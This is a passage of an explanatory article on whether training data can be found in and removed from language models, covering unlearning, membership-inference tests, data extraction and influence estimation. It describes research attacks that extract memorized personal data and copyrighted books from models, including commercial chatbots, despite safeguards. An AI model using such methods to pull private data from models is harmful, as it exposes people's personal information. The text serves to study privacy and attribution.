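# Can specific training data be identified and removed from a trained model?

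## What a model keeps of its training data and what removing it could mean

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. It draws on two related problems: telling whether a given text was in the training data, and telling which training texts caused a given behaviour. People want data removed for different reasons. A person may find their home address in a chatbot's answer, a publisher may learn that a company trained on its novels without asking, and some developers worry about what their own models learned about growing dangerous viruses. All of them want the model to be as it would have been without the data. Whether that is possible depends on what training does with a text.

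### How training uses a text

A language model is a very large formula that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The numbers inside the formula are its parameters, or weights, and current models have billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the model's predictions are useless.

For each training text, the training program computes a loss, which measures how poorly the model predicted the text. The loss adds up, over all tokens, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, and a token with probability one in a thousand adds about 7. The program then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Then it moves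 every parameter a small step the other way:

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(x, θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters before the step and θ′ for the parameters after it, x is the text, ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. (Real programs average the gradient over a batch of texts before each step, which makes no difference to the argument.)

So one text changes many parameters, each by very little, and the next text changes the same ones again. The gradient also depends on the current parameters θ, which result from all the steps so far. If one web page had been missing early in training, every later step would have been slightly different. By the end, that page's contribution is a small change in billions of parameters, mixed with the contributions of everything that came after.

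### A phone number on four web pages

Suppose four web pages show the private phone number of a woman named Marta. The first is the contact page of a choir she used to run. The second is a classified ad for a bicycle, and the third is a word-for-word copy of that ad on another site. The fourth is a forum post in which a friend tells someone to call her. A company collected all four pages and trained a language model on them along with billions of others. Marta now wants the number removed.

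The model doesn't store the phone number in four rows that an engineer could find and delete, as a database might. The parameters that were adjusted by training on the choir page also produce English grammar and the usual layout of a phone number. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no clean way to identify and delete a specific training example from a model's parameters. The training dataset can be edited like a database, so the company could delete the four pages there and train a new model from scratch, but that would discard all the computation that went into the old one.

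### Memorization and generalization

Marta's pages can persist in the model in two ways. One is memorization, in which the model stores a training text and can reproduce it nearly word for word. The other is generalization, in which the model learns patterns that hold across many texts and also apply to new ones. For example, it can learn that an American phone number has ten digits and that the first three correspond to a region.

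Looking at an output does not always settle which of the two produced it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that contains the value of 2 to the power of 100, a number with 31 digits. A model that produces those digits may have stored them, or it may have done the multiplication. Their solution is to measure memorization by compression. A model that gives a text x the probability p(x) allows a compression program to write x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for the general patterns and gives x the probability r(x). What the trained model has memorized about x is the number of bits it saves beyond the reference:

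mem(x) ≈ log₂ max{p(x), r(x)} − log₂ r(x)

In Marta's case, a reference model that has learned the general patterns but nothing from her pages can only guess the last seven digits, so encoding them takes about 23 bits. If the trained model gives those digits a probability near 1, it has memorized about 23 bits.

Morris and colleagues then trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize from, so anything the models stored had to be memorized. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. I would not rely on the exact figure, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different set-up, though capacity also grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters there.

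Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold only about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about two thousandths of a bit per token. On average, then, the model can keep almost nothing of a text word for word.

Texts differ widely from the average, because some stay almost whole and most leave no verbatim trace. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large English corpus into which they had inserted chosen texts, including invented biographies, between 0 and 256 times each. With 16 copies in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already had the rest of a biography could extract the missing detail from an 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100% accuracy. An attacker with only the name did much worse. The same number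 of copies in a corpus five times as large left a weaker trace, and in smaller models texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. How much a model keeps of Marta's four pages therefore depends on their number, how much other text was in the corpus, when they came up in training and how large the model is.

In the same experiments, the models kept some details of a biography and lost others, so a model might reproduce the phone number from the bicycle ad but not the price. When Wei and colleagues replaced the identical copies with reworded versions, the larger model still reproduced the personal details. With many copies and an attacker who had only a name, it even reproduced them better than the model trained on identical copies. The choir page and the forum post may therefore reinforce each other, although they have almost no sentences in common.

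Language models can reproduce real phone numbers from their training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reported 16 memorized passages containing the contact details of private individuals. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) prompted the Pythia models, a family of open research models, with the text that comes just before personal information in their training data. The largest model they tested completed about 20% of email addresses exactly. For phone numbers, the rates ranged from about 1% to 5%, depending on the model and the format. Each of these rates is based on only one to four reproduced numbers, so they show that models can reproduce phone numbers but reveal little about how often.

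The Pythia tests also used only one continuation per prompt, built by taking the most probable token at each step, but users can ask again. If one attempt produces the number with probability q, then n attempts produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found a training passage that this method missed because one of its tokens was only the second most probable at that point. Random sampling produced the passage 16% of the time. On a set of company emails, the share of passages that one Pythia model could reproduce rose from 1.3% with the usual test to 9% with unlimited attempts. Phone numbers with more copies in the training data were produced more often. Whether a model "has" Marta's number is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how many attempts are allowed.

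### Four things Marta could be asking for

The simplest thing to remove is the record, meaning the four pages in the company's stored dataset. An engineer can delete them once she finds them, but finding them is hard. Almost everything the best earlier search rules flagged as a phone number was something else, such as a part number. Subramani and colleagues therefore wrote new rules, but even with those, only about 30% of the hits were real. Deleting the record also does nothing to a model already trained on it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* warned that a model can become "an unintentional archive for removed data", which would be Marta's situation if all four websites took their pages down tomorrow.

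Removing the pages' effect on the parameters is a different job. The effect is the difference between the model the company has and the model it would have had without the pages. Researchers call the data whose effect should go the forget set, and the rest of the training data the retain set. Their usual reference for success is the retrained model, which someone trains from scratch on the retain set alone. Training starts from random parameters and takes the texts in random order, so two runs on the same data end in different places, and it makes no sense to demand one particular set of numbers. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, state the strict requirement in terms of distributions. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

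U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D without F)

and some methods meet this standard without a full retraining run, if the developer prepared for it in advance. The standard is only as good as the choice of F, though. If the engineer finds three of the four pages, a perfect method will remove every effect of those three, and the model may still produce the number because of the forum post.

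Marta probably cares little about the model's parameters, but she minds that it connects this phone number with her. That connection is a fact, and it may come from several texts or from none in particular. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which appeared outright in the training data, from latent information, which can be derived from patterns the model learned. In their example, one text has Carlos going to Susan's house on Thursday and another has Susan living in Philadelphia. A model can combine the two to produce Carlos's whereabouts, which no text contained. The last seven digits of a phone number are among the hardest facts to derive, but the area code can be derived from any text about where Marta lives. Subramani and colleagues found that models recited area codes about five times as often as whole numbers. Xu and colleagues point out that a request to remove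 a fact or an ability may not identify any training records. In that case there is no obvious forget set, and so no retrained model to compare with.

The last candidate is the outputs that contain the number. The number in these outputs can come from sources other than the training data, such as the forum post pasted into the prompt by a user, a web search, or notes the system keeps from earlier conversations. The company can also block these outputs with a filter between the model and the user, without changing the model.

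### From removal to suppression

The first work on unlearning was meant to estimate a model's accuracy, not to protect privacy. *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000) studied support vector machines, classifiers whose dividing line between two classes depends on only some of the training examples, mostly those near the line. It showed how to remove an example by lowering its weight to zero in steps while adjusting the other weights, which gives exactly the solution that training without the example would have given. Accuracy can then be estimated by leaving out each example in turn and checking whether the resulting model still classifies it correctly.

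Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Their motives included privacy and security, since attackers can slip false examples into the training data of a malware detector. They also mention a colleague who lent out a laptop and then kept getting news about the quiz show "Jeopardy!". Their method works for models that depend on their training data only through a small number of sums. To forget an example, one subtracts its term from each sum and recomputes the model. For one malware detector, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. The method does not work for neural networks, because a text's effect on the parameters depends on where earlier texts had already moved them, so there is no fixed term to subtract.

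Much of the later motive for research on unlearning came from law. Cao and Yang cite the ruling of the European Union's highest court on the "right to be forgotten", under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and its right to erasure took effect in 2018. Many researchers read that right as covering trained models, though this is still disputed. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning by December 2024, of which only 20 came from before 2016 and more than half from 2024.

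By then the goal of unlearning had widened to include control over a model's outputs. A classifier picks its output from a short fixed list, such as cat or dog, and nobody needs to stop it from producing the word "cat". A generative model can produce any text, so people began to object to its outputs as well as its training data. Retraining had also become so expensive that changing the outputs was often the only option a developer could afford. Bogen and colleagues therefore describe unlearning as a field with two goals, removal and suppression. Removal takes away the effect of specific training data on the parameters. Suppression uses further training or filters around the model to make specific content less likely in the outputs, regardless of what the parameters still hold. In their view, suppression arguably has little to do with unlearning.

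Achieving one goal doesn't guarantee the other. A model that declines to give Marta's number may still hold it, and refusal would probably not satisfy a law that requires removing the data. Conversely, Bogen and colleagues note that even after the company has removed all the data containing a phone number, a model might still generate it from what it learned about phone numbers in general. Removal therefore can't guarantee that the number will never appear, but for a phone number this seems a minor worry. Someone who already has the area code would need millions of guesses and could not tell which one was right. In a related test by Hayes and colleagues, the model reproduced practically none of the emails it had never trained on, even with tens of thousands of attempts. The worry is much more serious for things that a model can infer. Bogen and colleagues describe a person whose records the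 company has removed, but whose health a model can still guess from the records of similar people once a user supplies an address and some demographic details.

Suppressing Marta's number may require the company to keep it on file, because the filter that blocks it needs something to compare each output with.

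## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Before Marta can ask the company to remove her pages, she has to know whether it trained its model on them. Few companies publish their training data, so the model itself may be her only evidence. Membership inference is a statistical test that uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given text was in its training data.

A text is a member if it was in the training dataset, regardless of how much it changed the model. The choir page may be a member and still have left no measurable trace. But if the company kept only one of the two identical bicycle ads, the other web page is not a member, even though the model trained on every word of it. A useful test therefore has to treat near-copies as the same text.

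### The likelihood-ratio test

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it is trained on, so the simplest test flags any text with a low loss. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) instead trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between inputs it was trained on and new ones. They tested this method on classifiers from Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where showing that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person was in hospital.

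The trouble with low loss is that some texts are simply easy to predict. A standard cookie notice has a low loss even in a model that never saw that copy, and a strange poem may have a high loss in a model that did see it. What matters is whether the loss is lower than it would have been without the text. The likelihood-ratio attack, which comes from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), estimates this by training other models. The tester draws many random halves from a large pool of texts and trains a reference model on each, so about half of the reference models have seen any given text x. That gives two groups of losses on x, one from models that trained on it and one from models that didn't. The tester fits a distribution to each group and asks which of them better explains ℓ, the loss of the model under test:

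Λ(x) = p(ℓ | trained with x) / p(ℓ | trained without x)

The test flags x as a member if Λ is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. Researchers therefore report the share of members caught at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged). They also report the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

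Even a test with few false alarms can be wrong about most of the texts it flags if few of the texts tested were in the training data. Suppose a test flags 10% of members (texts in the training data) and 1% of non-members, and someone runs it on 10,000 texts, 100 of which are members. It flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so only about 9% of the flagged texts are members. If half of the 10,000 texts were members, about 91% of the flagged texts would be members.

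### How well the tests work on language models

Several early studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on language models. They used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, but old and new texts also differ in many other ways, such as which events they mention. Das and colleagues later showed that simple classifiers could beat the reported attacks on such benchmarks without using the model. When Duan, Suri and colleagues took members and non-members from the same sources in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the attacks barely beat guessing.

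Training even one large language model is expensive, so none of those attacks involved training new reference models, and a stronger attack might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 of them at a time. When models saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was 0.553 for the largest model. One small model's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it saw half as many texts twice each.

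Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on members and non-members matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent.

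*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the ideal one. The researchers repeated one official training stage of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using the same data in the same order except for 7,814 documents that they swapped in. Each had a partner of similar length, source and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went in. The institute's own model, which had trained on neither document in any pair, served as the reference.

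When the model saw a new document once, the inserted document gained more in likelihood than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much between documents that a test that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members caught only 3.8% of members. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99% of the documents flagged by this test would be non-members. Attacks without a reference model did little better than chance. One attack compares a text's loss with its compressed size. It did best for Shi and colleagues among the attacks that need no labelled examples, but its AUC here was only 0.517. Shi and colleagues had not matched their texts for difficulty, so part of their AUC of 0.68 may come from some texts being easier to predict.

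Some texts are much easier to detect than others. Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of text and detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. In a smaller experiment, the test detected 6% of papers inserted into the training data once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. Turning the model into a chatbot afterwards left 89% of the average effect in place. Marta would therefore have a better chance of detecting her ad if the company had used more copies of it, but all these figures rely on a reference model that nobody outside a closed company would have.

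### Whether a membership test can prove anything

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such a test can't convince a judge, however good it gets, because an outsider can't estimate its false-positive rate. This rate is the probability that the test would flag the text if the model had not trained on it. Estimating it would require retraining the model without the text, and an outsider has neither the data nor the money to do that.

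They reject several substitutes. Newer texts differ from older ones, which misled the early studies. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source years earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data. An author could also compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model not trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him.

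Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. Their model assigned higher likelihood to scientific papers it never saw, apparently because it had trained on other papers, and this gain was larger than the gain a paper got from being in the training data itself. They also partly answered the objection by finding that a reference model trained on the same data in a different random order was nearly as good as the exact counterfactual. A tester who has the developer's recipe and data can therefore estimate the false-positive rate fairly well, but could usually just search the data instead. For closed models, where people need the test most, the objection seems right to me.

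### Planted texts and whole collections

An author who plans ahead can get round the problem with a canary, a random string planted in a text before publication. Say Marta had drawn one code at random from a list 𝒳 of 1,000 codes and hidden it in the choir page. Later she measures the model's loss on all 1,000 and checks whether hers is among the k lowest. If the model never trained on her code, there is nothing special about it, and

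false-positive rate ≤ k / |𝒳|

With k = 10, that is 1%. She doesn't need to retrain anything, because the randomness comes from her own draw. Zhang and colleagues require that the draw be truly random and that the code not spread to other pages.

Marta's phone number is nearly an accidental canary because its last four digits are close to arbitrary. If the model ranks the correct four digits first among all 10,000 possibilities, it almost certainly trained on some page with her number, but the test wouldn't tell her which page.

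A developer's data filters can easily remove random codes. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) therefore proposes planting invented facts, such as the claim that "Heritage Pie" comes from Argentina. These read like ordinary text, and one can test for them by asking a chatbot questions. Neither method helps with pages that went online years ago.

People with many texts can also combine the weak evidence from each one. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method by Maini and colleagues that runs several weak membership tests on a whole collection and on comparable texts the model can't have seen, then checks whether the collection scores higher on average. In data from Banaei and colleagues, the inserted document's advantage within a pair averaged 0.71 standard deviations. Over m pairs, the average therefore lies about 0.71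 × √m standard errors above zero. A test at the 5% level needs about 2.5 standard errors to succeed 80% of the time, which takes 13 pairs. With an earlier public version of the model as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs.

Averaging removes noise but not bias. In a comparison of 13 scientific papers the model had never seen with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. So a newspaper with thousands of articles is better placed than Marta with four pages, but only if it held back articles of the same kind. The Harry Potter problem applies to those articles too.

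Most of these methods also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) uses only the model's output text. Its method fine-tunes the model on part of the collection and tests it on the rest. It reached an AUC of 0.979 on one small model.

### Getting the text back out

If a model produces a long passage word for word, researchers can tell that it trained on that passage without using a reference model. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, which is enormous for a few sentences of ordinary prose. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

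Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models for memorized passages from 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give each token a probability of about 87% on average. Most models had memorized little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It generated almost the whole Harry Potter novel when prompted with only the first few words.

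One control applied the procedure to a novel from 2025, which could not have been memorized. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵. In another control, Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced some Bible verses quoted in one such book. So extraction shows that a text was in the training data, but the text may have come from a source other than the book being tested.

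Commercial chatbots sometimes recite books despite safeguards against it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures count only passages of at least 100 words. The tests recovered 10% or less of most of the other books, and nothing from a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs.

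Shorter matches are much weaker evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-grade models on some of an author's books, gave them plot summaries of other books and reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction but rejects the 85–90% figure. That figure counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and the summaries may give away some of the wording. The study also had no control with books the models had never seen. Cooper published the critique after people preparing lawsuits asked about using the results as evidence.

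Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* how much a control can matter. They gave the largest OLMo 2 model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and 1.8% of comparable passages it had not trained on, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was just good prediction. They propose setting the threshold from such comparison texts every time, which brings back the difficulty of finding truly comparable texts. For a passage of several hundred words, the gap between results for trained and untrained text is so wide that a slight mismatch hardly matters.

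Failing to extract a text from a model does not show that the text was absent from the training data, since models memorize most training texts only weakly. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how well their membership attack detected it.

### Looking the text up

When the training data is public, Marta can search it for her number without statistical tests. Search tools for this use a suffix array, which lists every position in the dataset in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can then find any phrase among trillions of tokens about as easily as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced an Allen Institute tool of the same name that starts from a model's answer instead. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training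 data and retrieves the documents that contain them.

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did far worse than another method at ranking the true source first, because each new name broke up the match. For the same reason, Marta would have to search for her number with dashes, with spaces and with neither.

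In a lawsuit over a closed model, a court can sometimes order the developer to let the other side inspect the training data. Searching the data can also settle whether a text was included when extraction recovers almost none of it. For example, *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, is in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books on which Meta trained its Llama models. Yet Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the novel from any of the 14 models they tested.

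## The influence of a training example as a counterfactual

Even if Marta could prove that all four pages were in the training data, she would not have shown that any of them made the model produce her number. Whether a page did so depends on what the model would have produced if the company had trained it without that page, and nobody trained that version. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a model, and most of its methods start from this counterfactual.

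Let f(θ) be the output under study, such as the probability that the model answers a question about Marta with her number. As before, A is the training procedure and D is the training data. The leave-one-out influence of an example x is the change in the output had x been missing:

f(A(D without x)) − f(A(D))

If leaving out the choir page would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.7, the page's influence is −0.2. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces this measure to a 1982 book by the statisticians Cook and Weisberg. Measuring it for all n examples takes n + 1 training runs: one on the full dataset, and one for each example with that example left out. Nobody can do that for billions of web pages, so researchers try to predict the result without retraining.

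### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a shortcut from statistics. Instead of deleting an example, they change its weight slightly and work out how fast the parameters respond. Training on n examples minimises the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, θ). Call the parameters at the minimum θ̂. If x gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + ε ℓ(x, θ) instead, and the parameters shift by some amount Δ. The gradient is zero at the new minimum:

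∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇ℓ(x, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

Over a small shift, ∇R changes by about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Since ∇R(θ̂) was zero at the old minimum, the first term is just HΔ. Ignoring terms of order ε² leaves HΔ + ε ∇ℓ(x, θ̂) = 0, and therefore

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, θ̂)

The influence function is the rate of change per unit of weight. For the parameters it is −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, θ̂), and the chain rule turns it into a rate for any output f. Removing x means changing its weight by ε = −1/n, so the predicted effect of leaving it out is

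f(A(D without x)) − f(A(D)) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, θ̂)

An example therefore has a large influence on an output if its loss gradient is large, if moving the parameters in that direction changes the loss on the other examples little, and if the output is sensitive to the resulting shift.

For example, a model might have a single parameter θ and a loss of ½(x − θ)² on a number x. Training it on 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives their mean, so θ̂ = 4. The gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing 10 changes θ̂ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5, but retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

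The estimate is too small because H still includes the contribution of the number 10. Only three examples remain after the removal, so −6 should be divided by 3 instead of 4, which gives the correct change of −2. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses this correction, known as a Newton step. The Newton step is exact for a quadratic loss like this one, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for every set of examples removed. With a million numbers instead of four, the uncorrected estimate would be off by only about a millionth of the change.

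For a model with p parameters, the Hessian H has p² entries, far too many to store for a large network. Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹ ∇f(θ̂) without storing H, by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one gradient. They do this approximation once per output, and then calculating each training example's influence requires only that example's gradient.

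The method worked well on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum. When Koh and Liang trained one on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing an image closely matched the effects measured by retraining without it. They also trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deliberately removing most of the children who had not returned. Three of the four children left in the training data had returned, and the model misjudged many other children. For one of these errors, those four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

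### Four copies of one number

The leave-one-out definition gives a strange answer for Marta. Suppose any one of her four pages is enough to teach the model her number. Leaving out the choir page changes nothing, because the ad, its copy and the forum post are still there. The same is true of each of the other pages, so all four have zero influence, even though the model wouldn't have the number if all four were left out. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two stones hit a window at once and either would have broken it, removing just one would not have saved the window.

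*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues against treating leave-one-out as a gold standard, partly because removing a training example may barely change a classifier's decisions, even if a test example is an exact copy of it.

Real models learn more gradually than the one in my four-page story, but measurements show the same problem. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) compared unique records with records that had near-duplicates in the training data. Self-influence, the effect of a record on the model's performance on that same record, averaged 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for those with near-duplicates. Yet the model's output overlapped with the original text about five times as much for the near-duplicated records. Near-duplicates therefore make a text easier to extract but lower the measured influence of each copy.

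The pattern of scores can reveal near-duplicates. The most influential training example was on average 9.1 times as influential as the second most influential for unique records, but only 1.3 times as influential for records with near-duplicates. When several pages have similar scores, the model may therefore have learned the same thing from them.

Adding up the influence estimates for each page does not solve the problem. Influence functions predict the effect of removing a group as the sum of the individual effects. Once the model predicts Marta's number with near certainty, each page's gradient for those digits is close to zero, so the four estimates add up to almost nothing. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) notes that clusters could cause this error. However, in its experiments, which removed up to 25% of the training data, the estimates tracked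 the real effects of large, coherent groups surprisingly well, even if they were usually too small. The effect of removing exact or near-exact copies is harder to estimate than that of removing most groups.

Leaving out all four pages together would reveal their full effect, but this requires knowing which pages belong together. Trying every combination is infeasible, since even 100 pages have about 10³⁰ subsets.

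### Dividing the credit

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, wanted to know how to compensate people for their data. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let V(S) be the score of a model trained on a subset S of the data. The Shapley value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of those subsets that are the same size as S. Adding the examples one at a time, recording how much the score changes when i is added, and averaging over all possible orders gives the same value.

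For Marta's pages, the score is 1 if the model can output her number and 0 otherwise. Whichever page comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other three add nothing. Each page comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets a quarter of the credit.

Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula from three requirements. An example that never changes the score has a value of zero, two examples that always make the same difference have the same value, and if the score is a sum of separate scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for each of them. Only the Shapley formula meets all three, up to a constant factor. Computing it exactly would require a number of training runs that grows exponentially with the number of examples, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the examples and stop going through each order when further examples barely change the score.

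The Shapley value divides payment or responsibility among pages, but it doesn't predict what happens after a deletion. The choir page's share is a quarter, yet removing that page alone would not make the model any less likely to produce the number, as leave-one-out correctly shows. The shares also depend on how often people copied a text. If someone reposted the bicycle ad once more, each page's share would fall to a fifth, but the ad's three copies together would get three fifths.

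### Why the estimate fails in deep networks

The derivation of the influence function assumed that the loss was convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and that training reached this point. Deep networks violate both assumptions. Their loss has many minima, so retraining from scratch may lead to a different one. Their Hessian may have no inverse, so researchers add a small number λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If they continued without x, much of the change in the model would come from the extra training rather than from removing x.

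Randomness is a further problem, because two runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of one page. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var[f]

Here f is the output of a newly retrained model, and the averages are over the random choices made in training. A better attribution method can reduce only the first part, because the second part, the variance between runs, is the same for every method.

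In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested influence estimates on five small image classifiers by removing random examples one at a time and retraining from scratch. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. These figures are noisy, with only 20 removals per network, but they are no evidence that the estimates are reliable. When retraining started from the finished model, the correlations were still low, from −0.28 to 0.51. Koh and Liang had reported 0.86 for a small network in that easier setting, but they tested the 100 most influential examples, whose effects are easier to distinguish from noise.

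Bae and colleagues found that the estimates do accurately predict something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the result of editing the finished model, with parameters θₛ, to raise its loss on x while changing as little else as possible. The edited parameters θ minimise

(1/n) Σ B(xᵢ; θ, θₛ) − (1/n) ℓ(x, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The Bregman divergence B measures how much the model's prediction on each training example has changed, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their old values. The influence estimates correlated with this quantity at 0.81 to 0.99 across the five networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same target for language models, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a classical way to avoid the original theory's unrealistic assumptions.

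Bae and colleagues argue that this is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, among other uses. But it doesn't answer Marta's question about a model never trained on the page. The formula's first term even works against her, because it penalises any change in the model's predictions on the other three pages, which also contain her number.

### Following the training run

Some methods drop the assumption of a minimum and follow the training run itself. If x was used at step t, that step moved the parameters by −η ∇ℓ(x, θₜ). Skipping x would have left them shifted by η ∇ℓ(x, θₜ) in the opposite direction. TracIn, a method from 2020, estimates the immediate effect of this shift on the output and adds up the effects over the steps that used x:

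Σ η ∇f(θₜ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(x, θₜ)

In practice it uses a few saved versions of the model instead of every training step, and it ignores how later training changes the shift.

Unrolling takes the later steps into account. A shifted model has slightly different gradients, so each later step s multiplies the shift by I − ηHₛ, where I is the identity matrix and Hₛ is the Hessian at that step. After a run of k steps, the predicted effect of having skipped x at step t is

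η ∇f(θₖ)ᵀ (I − ηHₖ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηHₜ₊₁) ∇ℓ(x, θₜ)

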